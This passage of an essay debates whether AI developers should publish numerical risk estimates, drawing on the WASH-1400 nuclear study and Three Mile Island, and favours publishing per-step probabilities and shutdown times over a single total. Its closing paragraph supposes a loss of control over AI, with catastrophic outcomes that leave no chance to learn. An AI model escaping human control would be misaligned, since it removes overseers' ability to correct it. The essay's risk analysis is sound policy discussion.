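Some people think it is better to give no number than a bad one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. They also worry about settling too early on a simple score when one risk can unfold in many ways. WASH-1400 supports this view. Its executive summary reached far more people than its technical appendices, and the comparison with meteorites did not show how uncertain the figures were.

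Others reply that people will make decisions about AI anyway, and that an explicit number is easier to correct than an unstated assumption. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. WASH-1400 supports this view too, because engineers wouldn't have learned how much small leaks mattered without doing the calculations.

The nuclear example is a better argument for publishing numbers for each link than for publishing a total. The reviewers distrusted the overall risk, but over the years other engineers replaced failure rates and added missing branches. If a company publishes its shutdown times and the probability it gives to each step, others can correct them in the same way, which they can't do if it publishes only "q = 0.1%".

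Even with published links, improvement depends on people finding errors while they can still act on them. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, so the industry could study the accident and change its practices. Casper and Mindermann point out that society gets better at handling disruptions through practice but has few opportunities to practise. The worst outcomes of a loss of control would offer no such opportunities, so corrections would have to come from drills, small incidents and failed forecasts.
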